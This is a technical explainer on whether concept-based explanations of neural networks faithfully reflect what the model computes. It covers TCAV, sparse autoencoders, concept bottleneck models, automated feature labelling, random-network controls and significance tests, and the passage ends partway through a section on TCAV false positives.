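# Faithfulness and abstention in concept-based explanations of neural network predictions

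## What is a concept-based explanation, and when is it faithful?

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's prediction in terms a person understands. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a label such as "zebra", but the thousands of numbers it computes in between mean nothing to a reader. The explanation translates some of those numbers into properties like "striped" and states how much each contributed to the label.

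Researchers turned to concepts partly because they were dissatisfied with heat maps, the older tool. A heat map marks the pixels that mattered most to a prediction, so it shows where the evidence is but not what it is. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a standard image network labels "shovel". The heat map explains very little about this mistake. The concept-based explanation points to dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and to ski pants, which people tend to wear when they clear snow from a driveway.

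A concept is a property that a person can name or recognise and that serves as a unit of explanation. A method's vocabulary is the set of concepts it may use. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, cite a survey with a narrower definition, which admits only features "important for the model's decision-making process". That definition is too restrictive, because if every concept is important to the model by definition, we cannot ask whether an explanation lists one that played no part in the decision.

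### From activations to concepts

Most methods split the network into two parts. An encoder g turns the input x into a list of numbers, the activations h = g(x), and a head f turns these into the prediction f(h). An explanation gives each of k concepts a score cᵢ, which measures how strongly the concept is present in the input, and an importance αᵢ, which measures how much the concept contributes to the output. A photograph of a zebra on a lawn might get high scores for both "striped" and "grass", but a high importance for "striped" and almost none for "grass". Methods differ in where the concepts come from and in whether the designer has to build the network around them.

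Post-hoc methods explain a network that somebody has already trained, without changing it. The best-known one for named concepts comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. An analyst who wants to know whether stripes matter to the label "zebra" collects photographs of striped things and a batch of random photographs, runs both through the encoder, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction v at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side. To find out whether the concept matters for one photograph, the analyst computes the slope of the zebra output along that direction, ∇f(h)·v. If the slope is positive, a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra output. (The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive slope.)

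Other post-hoc methods discover their concepts, so nobody has to specify a concept such as stripes beforehand. Some cluster the activations of image fragments and treat each cluster as a concept. Fel and colleagues use matrix factorisation. They take the images that the network labels "chain saw", including those it mislabels, because they want to understand the model and not the people who labelled the data. They cut these images into crops, stack the crops' activations into a matrix A, and look for two smaller non-negative matrices such that A ≈ UWᵀ. W contains a handful of concept directions, and U gives the amount of each direction in each crop. For "chain saw", the method finds six directions, which seem to stand for the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The factorisation supplies only the directions, so a person has to look at the crops and name them.

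A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does the same job on a larger scale, and *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) counts SAEs among the most widely used methods of this kind. An SAE is a small network that represents the activations h as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. In the form given in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), it computes a code z = σ(Wᵀ(h − b₀) + b) and rebuilds the activations as Dz + b₀. The dictionary D typically has far more columns than h has entries, and each column is a candidate concept. Training pushes most entries of z to zero. The rebuilding step stops the encoder from producing features unrelated to the original activations, but it doesn't ensure that a person can understand those features.

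A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts the concepts and then predicts the label from them, so g outputs the list of concept scores and f receives nothing else. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one that grades arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and another that identifies 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact of the image, they can correct that score and the model recomputes the grade. Whether the scores carry only the information their names suggest depends on how the designer trains the model.

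In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) write the concepts from all these methods as functions of the activations h: v·h + b for a CAV, a single coordinate of h for a CBM, and v·h + b with negative values set to zero for an SAE. Each function gives a value for every possible h. None can indicate that the question of whether the concept is present does not arise, so a method needs an additional component to abstain.

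### Faithful, plausible, accurate, complete

A deliberately bad classifier helps to distinguish four properties that people often confuse. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a simple linear classifier trained on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It used an early layer of a large image network as its encoder. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw explanations that highlighted the snow, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

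Suppose a method explains one of the "wolf" predictions by "pointed ears" and "long muzzle". This explanation is plausible, meaning that it seems right to a person. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computed to reach its output. This network relied on snow, so the explanation isn't faithful. "Snow" would be a faithful explanation, even though it is a poor reason to call an animal a wolf.

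Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that mistaking a convincing explanation for a faithful one does harm. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it, and argue that the judge would be better off with no explanation. They also argue that people cannot rate faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at spotting the model's errors, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the model made its predictions.

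If people cannot judge faithfulness, it has to be measured another way. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, use a surrogate, a simple function s that approximates the network's output from the explanation alone. For an explanation E(x), they sum the distance between f(g(x)) and s(E(x)) over the inputs. A perfectly faithful explanation would give zero. In practice some gap always remains, because a readable explanation has to leave things out, so Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree rather than as a yes-or-no verdict. There is no agreed measure yet. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the proxies for it rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

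Concept labels are accurate if the features they list are present in the image, but this does not make the explanation faithful. In the wolf example, the animal does have the pointed ears that the explanation lists, yet the explanation is unfaithful. Koh and colleagues distinguish concept accuracy from task accuracy, which concerns the final label, but high scores on both still don't establish faithfulness. Their bird data assigns concept labels by species, so if more than half of the crows have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". A network could therefore score well on wing colour by recognising a crow from its shape, without using any information from the wing. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), which examines models trained on the same photographs, makes the general point that neither accuracy figure shows that a prediction depends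 on something a person could see in the image.

Completeness is the degree to which the vocabulary carries the information needed to reproduce the prediction. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, train a small network to turn the concept scores back into activations, feed these to the original head, and see how well it still predicts the labels. Their completeness score is

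(best accuracy from the concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the original network − chance),

so that 1 means the concepts preserve all of the network's accuracy and 0 means they do no better than guessing. They give an example in which every listed concept is one the network really uses and completeness is nonetheless zero. Take a network that answers yes when an odd number of m independent yes-or-no properties hold, each as likely as not. Somebody who knows all but one of them can still only toss a coin.

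Yeh and colleagues point out that a set of concepts can be very complete and still make no sense to people. A complete set can also be unfaithful. On photographs like the 20 in the wolf training set, a score for "wolf's head" would reproduce the classifier's output almost perfectly because wolves and snow always appear together, even though the classifier does not depend on heads. Kumar and Ahuja observe that completeness also does not depend on the importances assigned to the concepts. One could shuffle the importances at random, tell the user that grass matters most, and get the same completeness score.

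### What it means to abstain

Abstention means declining to give an output. Its standard form is selective prediction, in which a classifier answers if its confidence score for an input reaches a threshold τ and otherwise returns a reject symbol, usually written ⊥. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, traces the idea to a rule that Chow published in 1957. To derive the rule, suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention a penalty of r. An answer that is right with probability p has an average penalty of 1 − p, so the system should answer only when p is at least 1 − r. If r is 0.1, for example, it should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

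Coverage is the share of inputs for which the system does not abstain, and selective error is the error rate on those inputs. A classifier that answers 80 photographs out of 100 and gets 76 of those right has a coverage of 80% and a selective error of 5%. Neither number is much use without the other, since a system that answers only one very easy photograph in a thousand can have a selective error of zero. Raising the threshold usually lowers both, provided that the score ranks wrong answers below right ones. Rabanser shows that the common fix for badly scaled confidence scores cannot correct a bad ranking, because it rescales the scores without changing their order.

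With explanations there is more than one thing to withhold:

- One concept. Kim and colleagues discard a CAV that fails a statistical test, and the other concepts stay in the explanation.
- The whole explanation. Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso (2022), in *Learn to explain yourself, when you can*, modify a CBM so that it returns NULL in place of its concepts when it is too unsure of them. The user still gets a label, which comes from a second output that bypasses the concepts. An ordinary CBM, they note, gives a rationale for every prediction no matter what.
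- The prediction too. Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, add a check to models that predict through concepts. In their illustration, a skin image gets a 62% probability of melanoma where the system requires more than 90%, so it returns no diagnosis until a human expert has confirmed two of the concepts.

Coverage for explanations is simply the share of inputs that receive one. The error rate is harder to measure because test sets contain correct labels but not faithful explanations of what a network computed, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot supply those explanations. Lockhart and colleagues report "explanation accuracy" alongside "explanation coverage", but their accuracy is that of the concept labels. An unfaithful explanation with correct labels would therefore count as accurate, as would "pointed ears" for the wolf classifier.

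### Four ways in which no concept applies

"No concept applies" can mean four things, and they call for different kinds of abstention. The wolf classifier can illustrate all four.

In Case 1, none of the listed concepts is in the input. Suppose the vocabulary consists of "striped", "has a beak" and "has wheels", and the photograph shows a husky on a lawn. All the scores should be close to zero and the correct list is empty, but a method that always prints its three highest-scoring concepts will print all three. Low scores alone do not justify an empty list, however. If we add "snow" to the vocabulary, its score will also be close to zero, yet the absence of snow is why the classifier predicted "husky". A method must therefore check the importances as well as the scores before it returns an empty list.

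In the second case, a listed concept is present but the model does not use it, as with "pointed ears". Fel and colleagues warn that concepts which make sense to people need not be the ones a model uses to classify, and that an analyst can easily find what they expected to find. The failure can occur in the encoder or the head. Sometimes the encoder never represents the concept in a usable form. When Koh and colleagues tried to predict the bird attributes from an ordinary network with a linear classifier, the average error was 9.3%, against about 3% for their bottleneck models. At other times the concept is in the activations, but the head gives it no weight. An early layer of a large image network keeps plenty of detail about edges and colours, so ears may well be recoverable from the wolf classifier's activations, but that would not show that its predictions depend on them. The method should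 drop the unused concept and keep any that the model does use.

In case 3, the model used a feature that the vocabulary lacks. Here the list contains only parts of the animal, such as ears, muzzle and fur, and the photograph shows a wolf in snow. Case 2 also applies to each listed part, but removing the parts one by one would not address the missing feature. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes a version that is harder to spot, in which several listed concepts are mildly related to the prediction but the main one is missing. Each concept then seems acceptable when checked, but the explanation as a whole misleads. The method should give no explanation, or state that the listed concepts do not account for the prediction.

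In a CBM the same gap has other effects, because the model predicts the label from the concept scores alone. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on CBMs, describes two. The missing information may be lost, which lowers accuracy, or it may leak through the scores of other concepts, so that the score for "thick fur" partly encodes "snow".

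In the fourth case, the input or the network holds nothing meaningful. Given a picture of random static, the wolf classifier will still output "wolf" or "husky", since it has no third label. It will also keep producing labels if its weights are replaced with random numbers. In this case, the prediction should be withheld along with the explanation. Concept methods also return results when there is nothing meaningful to find. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a randomly chosen set of images "will still produce a CAV". This is unsurprising because a layer can have thousands of activations, while the analyst may have a few dozen photographs, and in that many dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any two small groups of points. Researchers can create this case deliberately by scrambling the weights or picking the concept images at random, so they know the right answer before they run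 the method.

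## Do the methods return an explanation when there is nothing to explain?

Scrambled weights and random inputs serve as negative controls, for which a sound method should find nothing. However, methods that discover their own concepts have limited ability to return nothing. The designer of an SAE fixes its dictionary size before training, so the SAE yields as many candidate concepts for a scrambled network as for a trained one. Any abstention therefore has to happen when the features are named.

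### How a discovered feature gets its name

A person can name the six "chain saw" directions by looking at six sets of crops, but a large SAE has tens of thousands of features, so researchers now use a language model to name them. They run a large dataset through the network and collect the inputs that activate each feature most. They show a selection of these inputs to the language model, ask what they have in common, and use its answer as the feature's label. To score the label, they give it to a language model judge along with new inputs and measure how well the judge predicts which ones activate the feature.

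Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three versions of this test for text, which a language model receives as tokens (words or pieces of words):

- In simulation, the judge estimates the feature's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the estimates and the real activations. This is expensive to compute.
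- In detection, the judge reads whole passages and picks out the ones that contain an activating token.
- In fuzzing, every passage has some of its tokens marked. In some passages the marks fall on activating tokens and in others they don't, and the judge decides which passages have correct marks.

Detection also works for images. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a label and up to 200 images, half of which activated the feature, and asked whether the label applied to each image. Guessing would score 50%. They first tested directions trained to represent known attributes of synthetic faces. The true names scored 88.2% and the machine-written labels 85.2%, so the labeller does well when there is a clear concept to name. For features discovered by an SAE, the best settings scored about 67% on faces, 70% on tissue slides and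 71% on satellite images. These labels do better than guessing, but much worse than the true names of known attributes. We can't tell from the score whether the labeller missed the concepts or many of the features have no name to find.

Which inputs the labeller is given also matters. One feature in the tissue data seemed to represent weak staining, but its strongest activations came from empty slides, so a labeller given only those would be naming the feature from empty images. When Meissen and colleagues used the most extreme images instead of a wider range, the score on tissue fell from 69.9% to 63.6%.

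### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues ran the whole process on networks that could not have learned any concepts. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model updates a running list of numbers for every token, and they trained a separate SAE on these numbers at each layer (at every second or fourth layer in the two largest models). They did this for five variants:

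- the ordinary trained model;
- the same model with random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each original weight matrix;
- the same again, but with the trained embeddings left in place (the embeddings are the table that turns each token into its initial list of numbers);
- the model as it stood before its first step of training;
- a control, which kept the trained weights but replaced the embedding of every token with fresh noise each time the token occurred.

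In the control, each occurrence of a word such as "dog" enters the network as a different list of numbers, so no description of the text should predict a feature's activations. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, write the labels and act as judge. They mostly used fuzzing because it takes little compute and its scores correlate with those from simulation. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the judge ranks a passage with correct marks above one with incorrect marks, and is 0.5 for a judge that guesses.

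On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained network and the three untrained or scrambled ones overlapped, and only the control was near chance. The random networks were also generally closer to the trained one than to the control on measures of how well the SAE rebuilds the activations. The results held when Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary size, and when they trained SAEs for two of the models on ten times as much text.

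The smallest models, at 70 million parameters, were a partial exception because their random variants scored relatively low. The gap between trained and random networks narrowed as the models grew. This fits with Bricken and colleagues' 2023 finding that label scores separated trained from random networks when the network had a single layer. A researcher who ran the negative control only on a small model could therefore wrongly conclude that the scores are reliable for a large one. Heap and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs have more specific features, which makes the judge's task easier whether or not the network has learned anything.

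The features did differ in how widely their activation spread across tokens. For each feature, let pₜ be the share of its total activation that falls on token t, measured over the inputs that activate it most. The entropy −Σ pₜ log pₜ is zero if the feature activates on a single token and grows as the activation spreads over many. This entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model, stayed low in every layer of the random networks, and was high in every layer of the control. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and a good label score, as one would expect of a concept that different words can express.

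In one example from the paper, a feature in the model before training activated on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, training simulators and sports shoes. In another, a feature in a scrambled model activated on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting firm. Both features detect a string of letters, regardless of what the letters refer to. By contrast, one feature in layer 16 of the trained model seems to pick out building numbers in postal addresses from several countries. The digits differ each time, so the network must be using the context.

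A random network can produce such features because it does not destroy the structure of its input. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz + noise, where D is a dictionary and z is a long list with only a few non-zero entries, such as an indicator of which word is present. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + noise, which has the same form with WD as the dictionary, so an SAE can still recover z. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small artificial examples that random layers make their inputs look sparser than they were, and leave open which effect dominates.

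Heap and colleagues concede that a random network does perform a basic computation, passing on the structure of the text, and that an SAE may describe it faithfully. "Activates on the word 'trainers'" is a true statement about a feature of an untrained network, but it would be a mistake to infer from its high score that the network had learned a concept. The results also do not show that SAEs find nothing of value in trained models, and Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim this. In chess, where useful concepts such as a knight fork need not appear as rare, separate items in the input, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

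Llama 3.1 70B is well behind the best models of late 2026, and many of its labels were poor. It described the "Stark" feature as nouns for those "possessing or having authority over something". A better labeller would probably have named the word, but that would have raised the random networks' scores, because features that detect a single word are the easiest to describe.

### What a good score rewards

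The scores themselves are part of the problem. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that activates on pets. The six test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron activates on the dogs and the cat. The table gives the scores for four possible labels.

| Label | Recall: share of activating pictures that fit the label | Precision: share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron | Overlap: pictures that do both, divided by pictures that do either |
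|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A common way to check labels is to show people the most strongly activating inputs and ask whether the label fits. This measures only recall, so it can't detect a label that is too broad, such as "animal" for a feature that responds to pets. Measuring precision would detect that error but miss a label that is too narrow, such as "dog".

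Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two sanity checks for metrics that score explanations. One randomly deletes half of the correct concept labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The other adds incorrect labels, which imitates a description that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. Of 18 metrics, only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. The area under the ROC curve failed, as did scores computed on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs, a common way to save money on judging. They consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable.

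The choice of test inputs can determine whether an overly broad label is detected. Suppose a feature activates on one image in 1,000, and its label fits those images and just as many others. The label is then wrong half the time it applies. If the judge sees 100 activating images and 100 random others, it will get the first 100 right, and only about 0.1 of an image, on average, will fit the label by mistake. The F1 score will be close to 1 on this sample, although it would be 0.67 on the full dataset. To detect the problem, the researcher has to include near misses among the test images.

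Label scores can also stay high when the SAE is bad. Heap and colleagues deliberately limited some SAEs to a small dictionary and four active features at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard ones, but their labels scored about as well.

The score also covers only the inputs that activate a feature. Even a perfect score would not show how the feature affects the output, which we need to know to explain a prediction. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared how well each SAE's labels predicted activations with how well its features could steer the model's text. They amplified a feature while the model was writing, and a judge rated whether the text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The rank correlation between label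 quality and steering was 0.30. This means that for any two SAEs, the one with better labels was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they kept only the features that most changed the model's next-token predictions, the correlation fell to about zero. Steering is a demanding test, and a feature may contribute to a prediction without being useful for steering. Still, a high label score is weak evidence that the network relies on the feature.

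### Concepts found in pure noise

The Pythia experiment ran real text through untrained networks. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) did the reverse and fed meaningless input to a trained network. They used a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, trained on 1.4 billion such pairs. They ran 1.3 million images of random static through its image network and trained an SAE with 49,152 features on the activations at each of the 12 layers. The training data included no activations from real photographs.

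They then tested whether the features meant anything by running 50,000 ordinary photographs through CLIP and looking at the 16 that most activated each feature in a random sample. They counted a feature as interpretable if the category names of its 16 photographs had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.75 between their text embeddings. In a stricter test, which they call steerability, they added the feature's direction to the activations of 32 neutral photographs. The feature passed only if CLIP's label for all 32 switched to the feature's own category.

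Suresh and colleagues report that "a very large portion" of the concepts were interpretable and that a smaller but "non-negligible" number could steer the network. Their examples from layers 3 and 4 are mostly textures and positions, such as mesh or folded cloth, which one might expect static to resemble. Their examples from the last layer include jack-o'-lanterns, elephants in any pose, and cat faces.

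The evidence suggests that these explanations of static come mostly from the network, not the SAE. When static passes through CLIP's trained weights, the activations vary along directions that later layers use to recognise real things, so an SAE that returns one of these directions has found something real in the network. The steering test supports this, because a direction the SAE had made up would be unlikely to turn 32 out of 32 photographs into the same category. The network wrongly responds to static in terms of elephants and cats, so the prediction needs to be withheld as well as the explanation.

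Some of the error may also lie in the explainer. The directions were derived from static but labelled using photographs. The experiment shows that static moves the activations along an "elephant" direction, but not that it moves them as far as a picture of an elephant would. The similarity threshold is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar the category names of 16 randomly chosen photographs would be. Running the same static through a CLIP model with scrambled weights would show how much of the result depends on training.

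Suresh and colleagues also tested whether a second SAE would find the same concepts in static. They trained two sets of SAEs from different random starting points and found an overlap of 35% in the first three layers, 14% in layers 5 and 6, and 25% in the deeper ones. They interpret the dip as the network passing through a wide range of concepts in its middle layers. But SAEs are also unstable on ordinary data. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, cite work showing that SAEs trained on the same data from different starting points often learn substantially different features. Some of the disagreement about static may therefore come from the SAEs rather than the network.

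A second experiment is similarly ambiguous. Suresh and colleagues trained SAEs on normal images and text, then scrambled the inputs by shuffling patches or words. The scrambled inputs activated more features. Shuffling single words raised the average number of active features in layer 9 of a small Pythia model from about 68 to 149. The effect was much weaker for images, where the largest increase was 38 features on a base of 966 and the change at most other layers was below five. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the network imposes more concepts as the input loses structure. The increase could also occur because an SAE needs more features to reconstruct activations unlike any it trained on.

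They found a more direct link to behaviour in Gemma 2B, a small language model, which they asked to summarise 1,006 articles. They could predict with 73% accuracy, from the features an article activated, whether its summary would contain more made-up content than the median summary. Setting ten of the features to zero lowered the average score for made-up content from 0.91 to 0.72 in the worst quarter of the summaries. Almost any disturbance of the model could have lowered that average somewhat, because they picked those summaries for their high scores. Zeroing ten other features would help test this. If the result holds, feature activations could be used to decide when to withhold an output.

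### Testing a finding against random networks

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found statistically significant responses in parts of its brain. These arose by chance, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem and deeper ones.

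Its demonstration uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence and looked for correlations with whether the review was positive. At several layers they found directions with p-values below 0.05. They deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests, and they expect these weak correlations to disappear after correction. They also trained a simple classifier (a probe) on the activations, and it predicted the sentiment better than chance. The probe's result is harder to dismiss because the activations do contain information about sentiment, which comes from the words and survives the random layers, much as the word "trainers" did in Pythia.

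The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error. The result depends on the particular sample or random seed, or the analyst ran many tests without a correction.
- Misspecification. Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly, as any list of animal parts would for the wolf classifier that relied on snow.
- Non-identifiability. Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
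- A mismatch between measure and claim. For instance, a probe can read a concept off the activations, and the analyst reports that the network computes it.

The BERT demonstration combines estimation error with a mismatch between measure and claim. As a remedy, the paper proposes a test that compares the network with random versions of itself. The analyst computes a score T for the real network, such as the accuracy of a probe, then repeats the entire analysis on B networks with the same architecture and random weights. The p-value is

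p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

If three out of 100 random networks do as well as the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With B = 20, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just below 0.05, so the test need not take much computation. A test at the 5% level will pass a random network at most 5% of the time. This is a weaker guarantee than the paper's claim that no false finding of the dead-salmon kind can remain when all the weights in the comparison are random.

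In ordinary BERT, probes for sentiment beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed only in the middle layers. A third experiment probed a Pythia model for the latitude and longitude of place names. The random versions of the model kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did better than the random ones and were clearly ahead by the final layers.

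Failing the test doesn't mean that BERT has no representation of sentiment. It means that a probe on averaged activations cannot show one, because the words alone carry enough information to do about as well. The choice of random network determines what question the test answers. Scrambling everything asks whether training made any difference, whereas keeping the embeddings asks whether the layers add anything to them. Label scores like those on the largest Pythia model would presumably fail either version, since the trained and random curves overlap. (Tests for a single named concept, such as stripes, compare it with random sets of images instead.)

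Comparison with random networks does not help with non-identifiability, which the paper considers the most serious of the four. In its example, an input X is 0 or 1, the network copies it into two internal nodes A and B, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. "The network uses A", "the network uses B" and "the network uses both" all predict the output perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle which is right, because A and B are interchangeable, but intervening does. If we force A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas the explanation that it uses only B predicts 0. Without such an intervention, the paper says the method should return all the explanations that fit, which would be a form of partial abstention.

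*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also discusses five views that compete with its own. One is that better methods will fix these failures case by case. The paper replies that most of the fixes so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies under other names. Realists believe that a network implements one particular algorithm and that research should find it, but they too need evidence that singles it out. Others would rank explanations by simplicity and similar virtues, which helps in some cases but fails in the example of A and B. Bordt and colleagues propose to treat explanations as descriptive statistics, with no causal claims. This suits questions about what a network does on given inputs, but many researchers claim that a component carries out a certain step, which is a claim about what would happen if somebody changed that component. Pragmatists judge an explanation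 by its usefulness, but the paper answers that a benchmark of usefulness without a random comparison can also give empty explanations high scores.

The paper reasonably exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. The exemption covers much browsing of SAE features. But a label is no longer just a hypothesis once it appears in an explanation that people are meant to rely on.

### Can the labeller answer that no concept fits?

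Heap and colleagues ran a noise control in which no label could be right, but Llama wrote a label in every example they print. Some labels came close to a refusal, such as one that described the feature as various common words "with no specific part of speech or grammatical function standing out". But five of the control features shown with their scores got between 0.46 and 0.57, where guessing would get 0.5, so a rule that withholds every label scoring below 0.6 would have rejected all five.

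The same rule would have passed many labels from the random networks. It also does not distinguish a feature without a concept from a feature with a bad label. In layer 28 of the trained model, one feature activated on passages that mention Procter or Procter & Gamble. Llama described it as short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words, and this label scored 0.71. A slightly stricter threshold would have discarded the feature as meaningless, even though it had a clear concept and only the label was poor.

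Miller and colleagues explicitly allowed their labeller, Llama 3.1 8B, to decline to name a concept. They were studying whether one can change a single feature of a language model without disturbing the others, and they needed labels for 2,000 features in each of several SAEs. The labeller received up to 20 passages from school maths problems, each with the activating token in brackets. It was instructed to find the most specific concept shared by nearly all the bracketed words and to quote at least one of them. If it could not quote a specific word, it had to reply "No coherent concept."

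This condition is not quite right. A labeller given 20 unrelated words can always quote two of them and invent a category that covers both, and the instructions encourage it to name a category when the words differ. It might also refuse to label a feature for an abstract pattern because no particular word captures the pattern. Only a count on known cases can show how often the labeller refuses and whether it is right to.

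The score that Miller and colleagues used would not show whether a labeller invents concepts for features that have none, either. They gave the judge, again Llama 3.1 8B, a label and five passages, and told it to choose the passage that fitted best. It chose correctly between 37% and 47% of the time, against 20% for guessing. If we assume that the judge either recognises the right passage or guesses, it recognised the passage for between about a fifth and a third of the labels. For the rest, the label may be bad, the feature may have no concept, or the small judge may have made a mistake. Because the judge must always choose a passage, the label "No coherent concept" would score no better than a guess even when it was correct, so a labeller tuned to this score would learn never to abstain.

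One of the labels also shows why a coherent concept may not be enough. The labeller described a feature as "Aquarium capacity or fish population size", which fits the passages that activated it most, about aquariums and fish tanks. When Miller and colleagues inserted this feature in place of the one for the name Mike, the model solved the same maths problem, but about a man called Aquaman. The label fairly summarised what activated the feature, but nobody could have predicted this effect from it.

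Measuring abstention in labelling would require two sets of features with known answers: one where the labeller should always refuse, like the noise control of Heap and colleagues, and one where it should never refuse, like the face attributes of Meissen and colleagues. Together they would show how many real concepts the labeller covers and how often it invents one, like the coverage and selective error reported for a classifier. Features from randomly weighted networks would need separate treatment, because "the word 'Stark'" is a correct label there and "No coherent concept" is not.

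## Can a statistical test reject a concept the model does not use?

Concept methods have been able to report that they found no relevant concept since 2017, when Kim and colleagues introduced the CAV. Because random images also yield a CAV, they added a significance test and discarded any concept that failed it. Later researchers have replaced nearly every part of that test, but they still require a concept to pass a test before they include it in an explanation. The test starts from the null hypothesis that the concept is irrelevant and rejects it only if the data would be surprising under that hypothesis. Otherwise, the method leaves the concept out.

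### How TCAV tests a concept

To test whether stripes matter to the label "zebra", an analyst first trains a "striped" CAV. Kim and colleagues needed as few as 30 concept images for this step. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which the slope S = ∇f(h)·v is positive. The analyst repeats the process, typically 500 times, using the same striped images and a new random batch each time, and then uses a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5.

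The t-test divides the distance between the average score and 0.5 by the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of runs. If the result is large, the analyst concludes that stripes matter.

An irrelevant concept often would not score 0.5 on average, although this reasoning assumes it would. If the head f is linear, the gradient ∇f is the same for every photograph, so for any given direction S has the same sign for all of them. Every direction therefore scores exactly 0 or 1, even one derived from random images. Real heads are not linear, but they are closer to linear in the last layers of a network.

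The repeated runs are also less informative than they seem. All 500 use the same striped images, so if most of those happen to show clothing, the CAV is biased towards clothing every time. Repetition averages out only the variation between random batches, but the standard error keeps shrinking as runs are added. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error over 500 runs is about 0.0045, and an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5. This result would be highly significant, although it could easily come from which striped images were chosen.

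### Shuffling the labels

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, measured how often the t-test accepts irrelevant concepts. Using GoogLeNet, a standard image network, they paired textures with the label "great white shark" and colours with the label "apron", because these looked unrelated. They tested each pairing at five layers and counted every significant result as a false positive. TCAV's false positive rate was 100%, with or without a correction for the number of tests.

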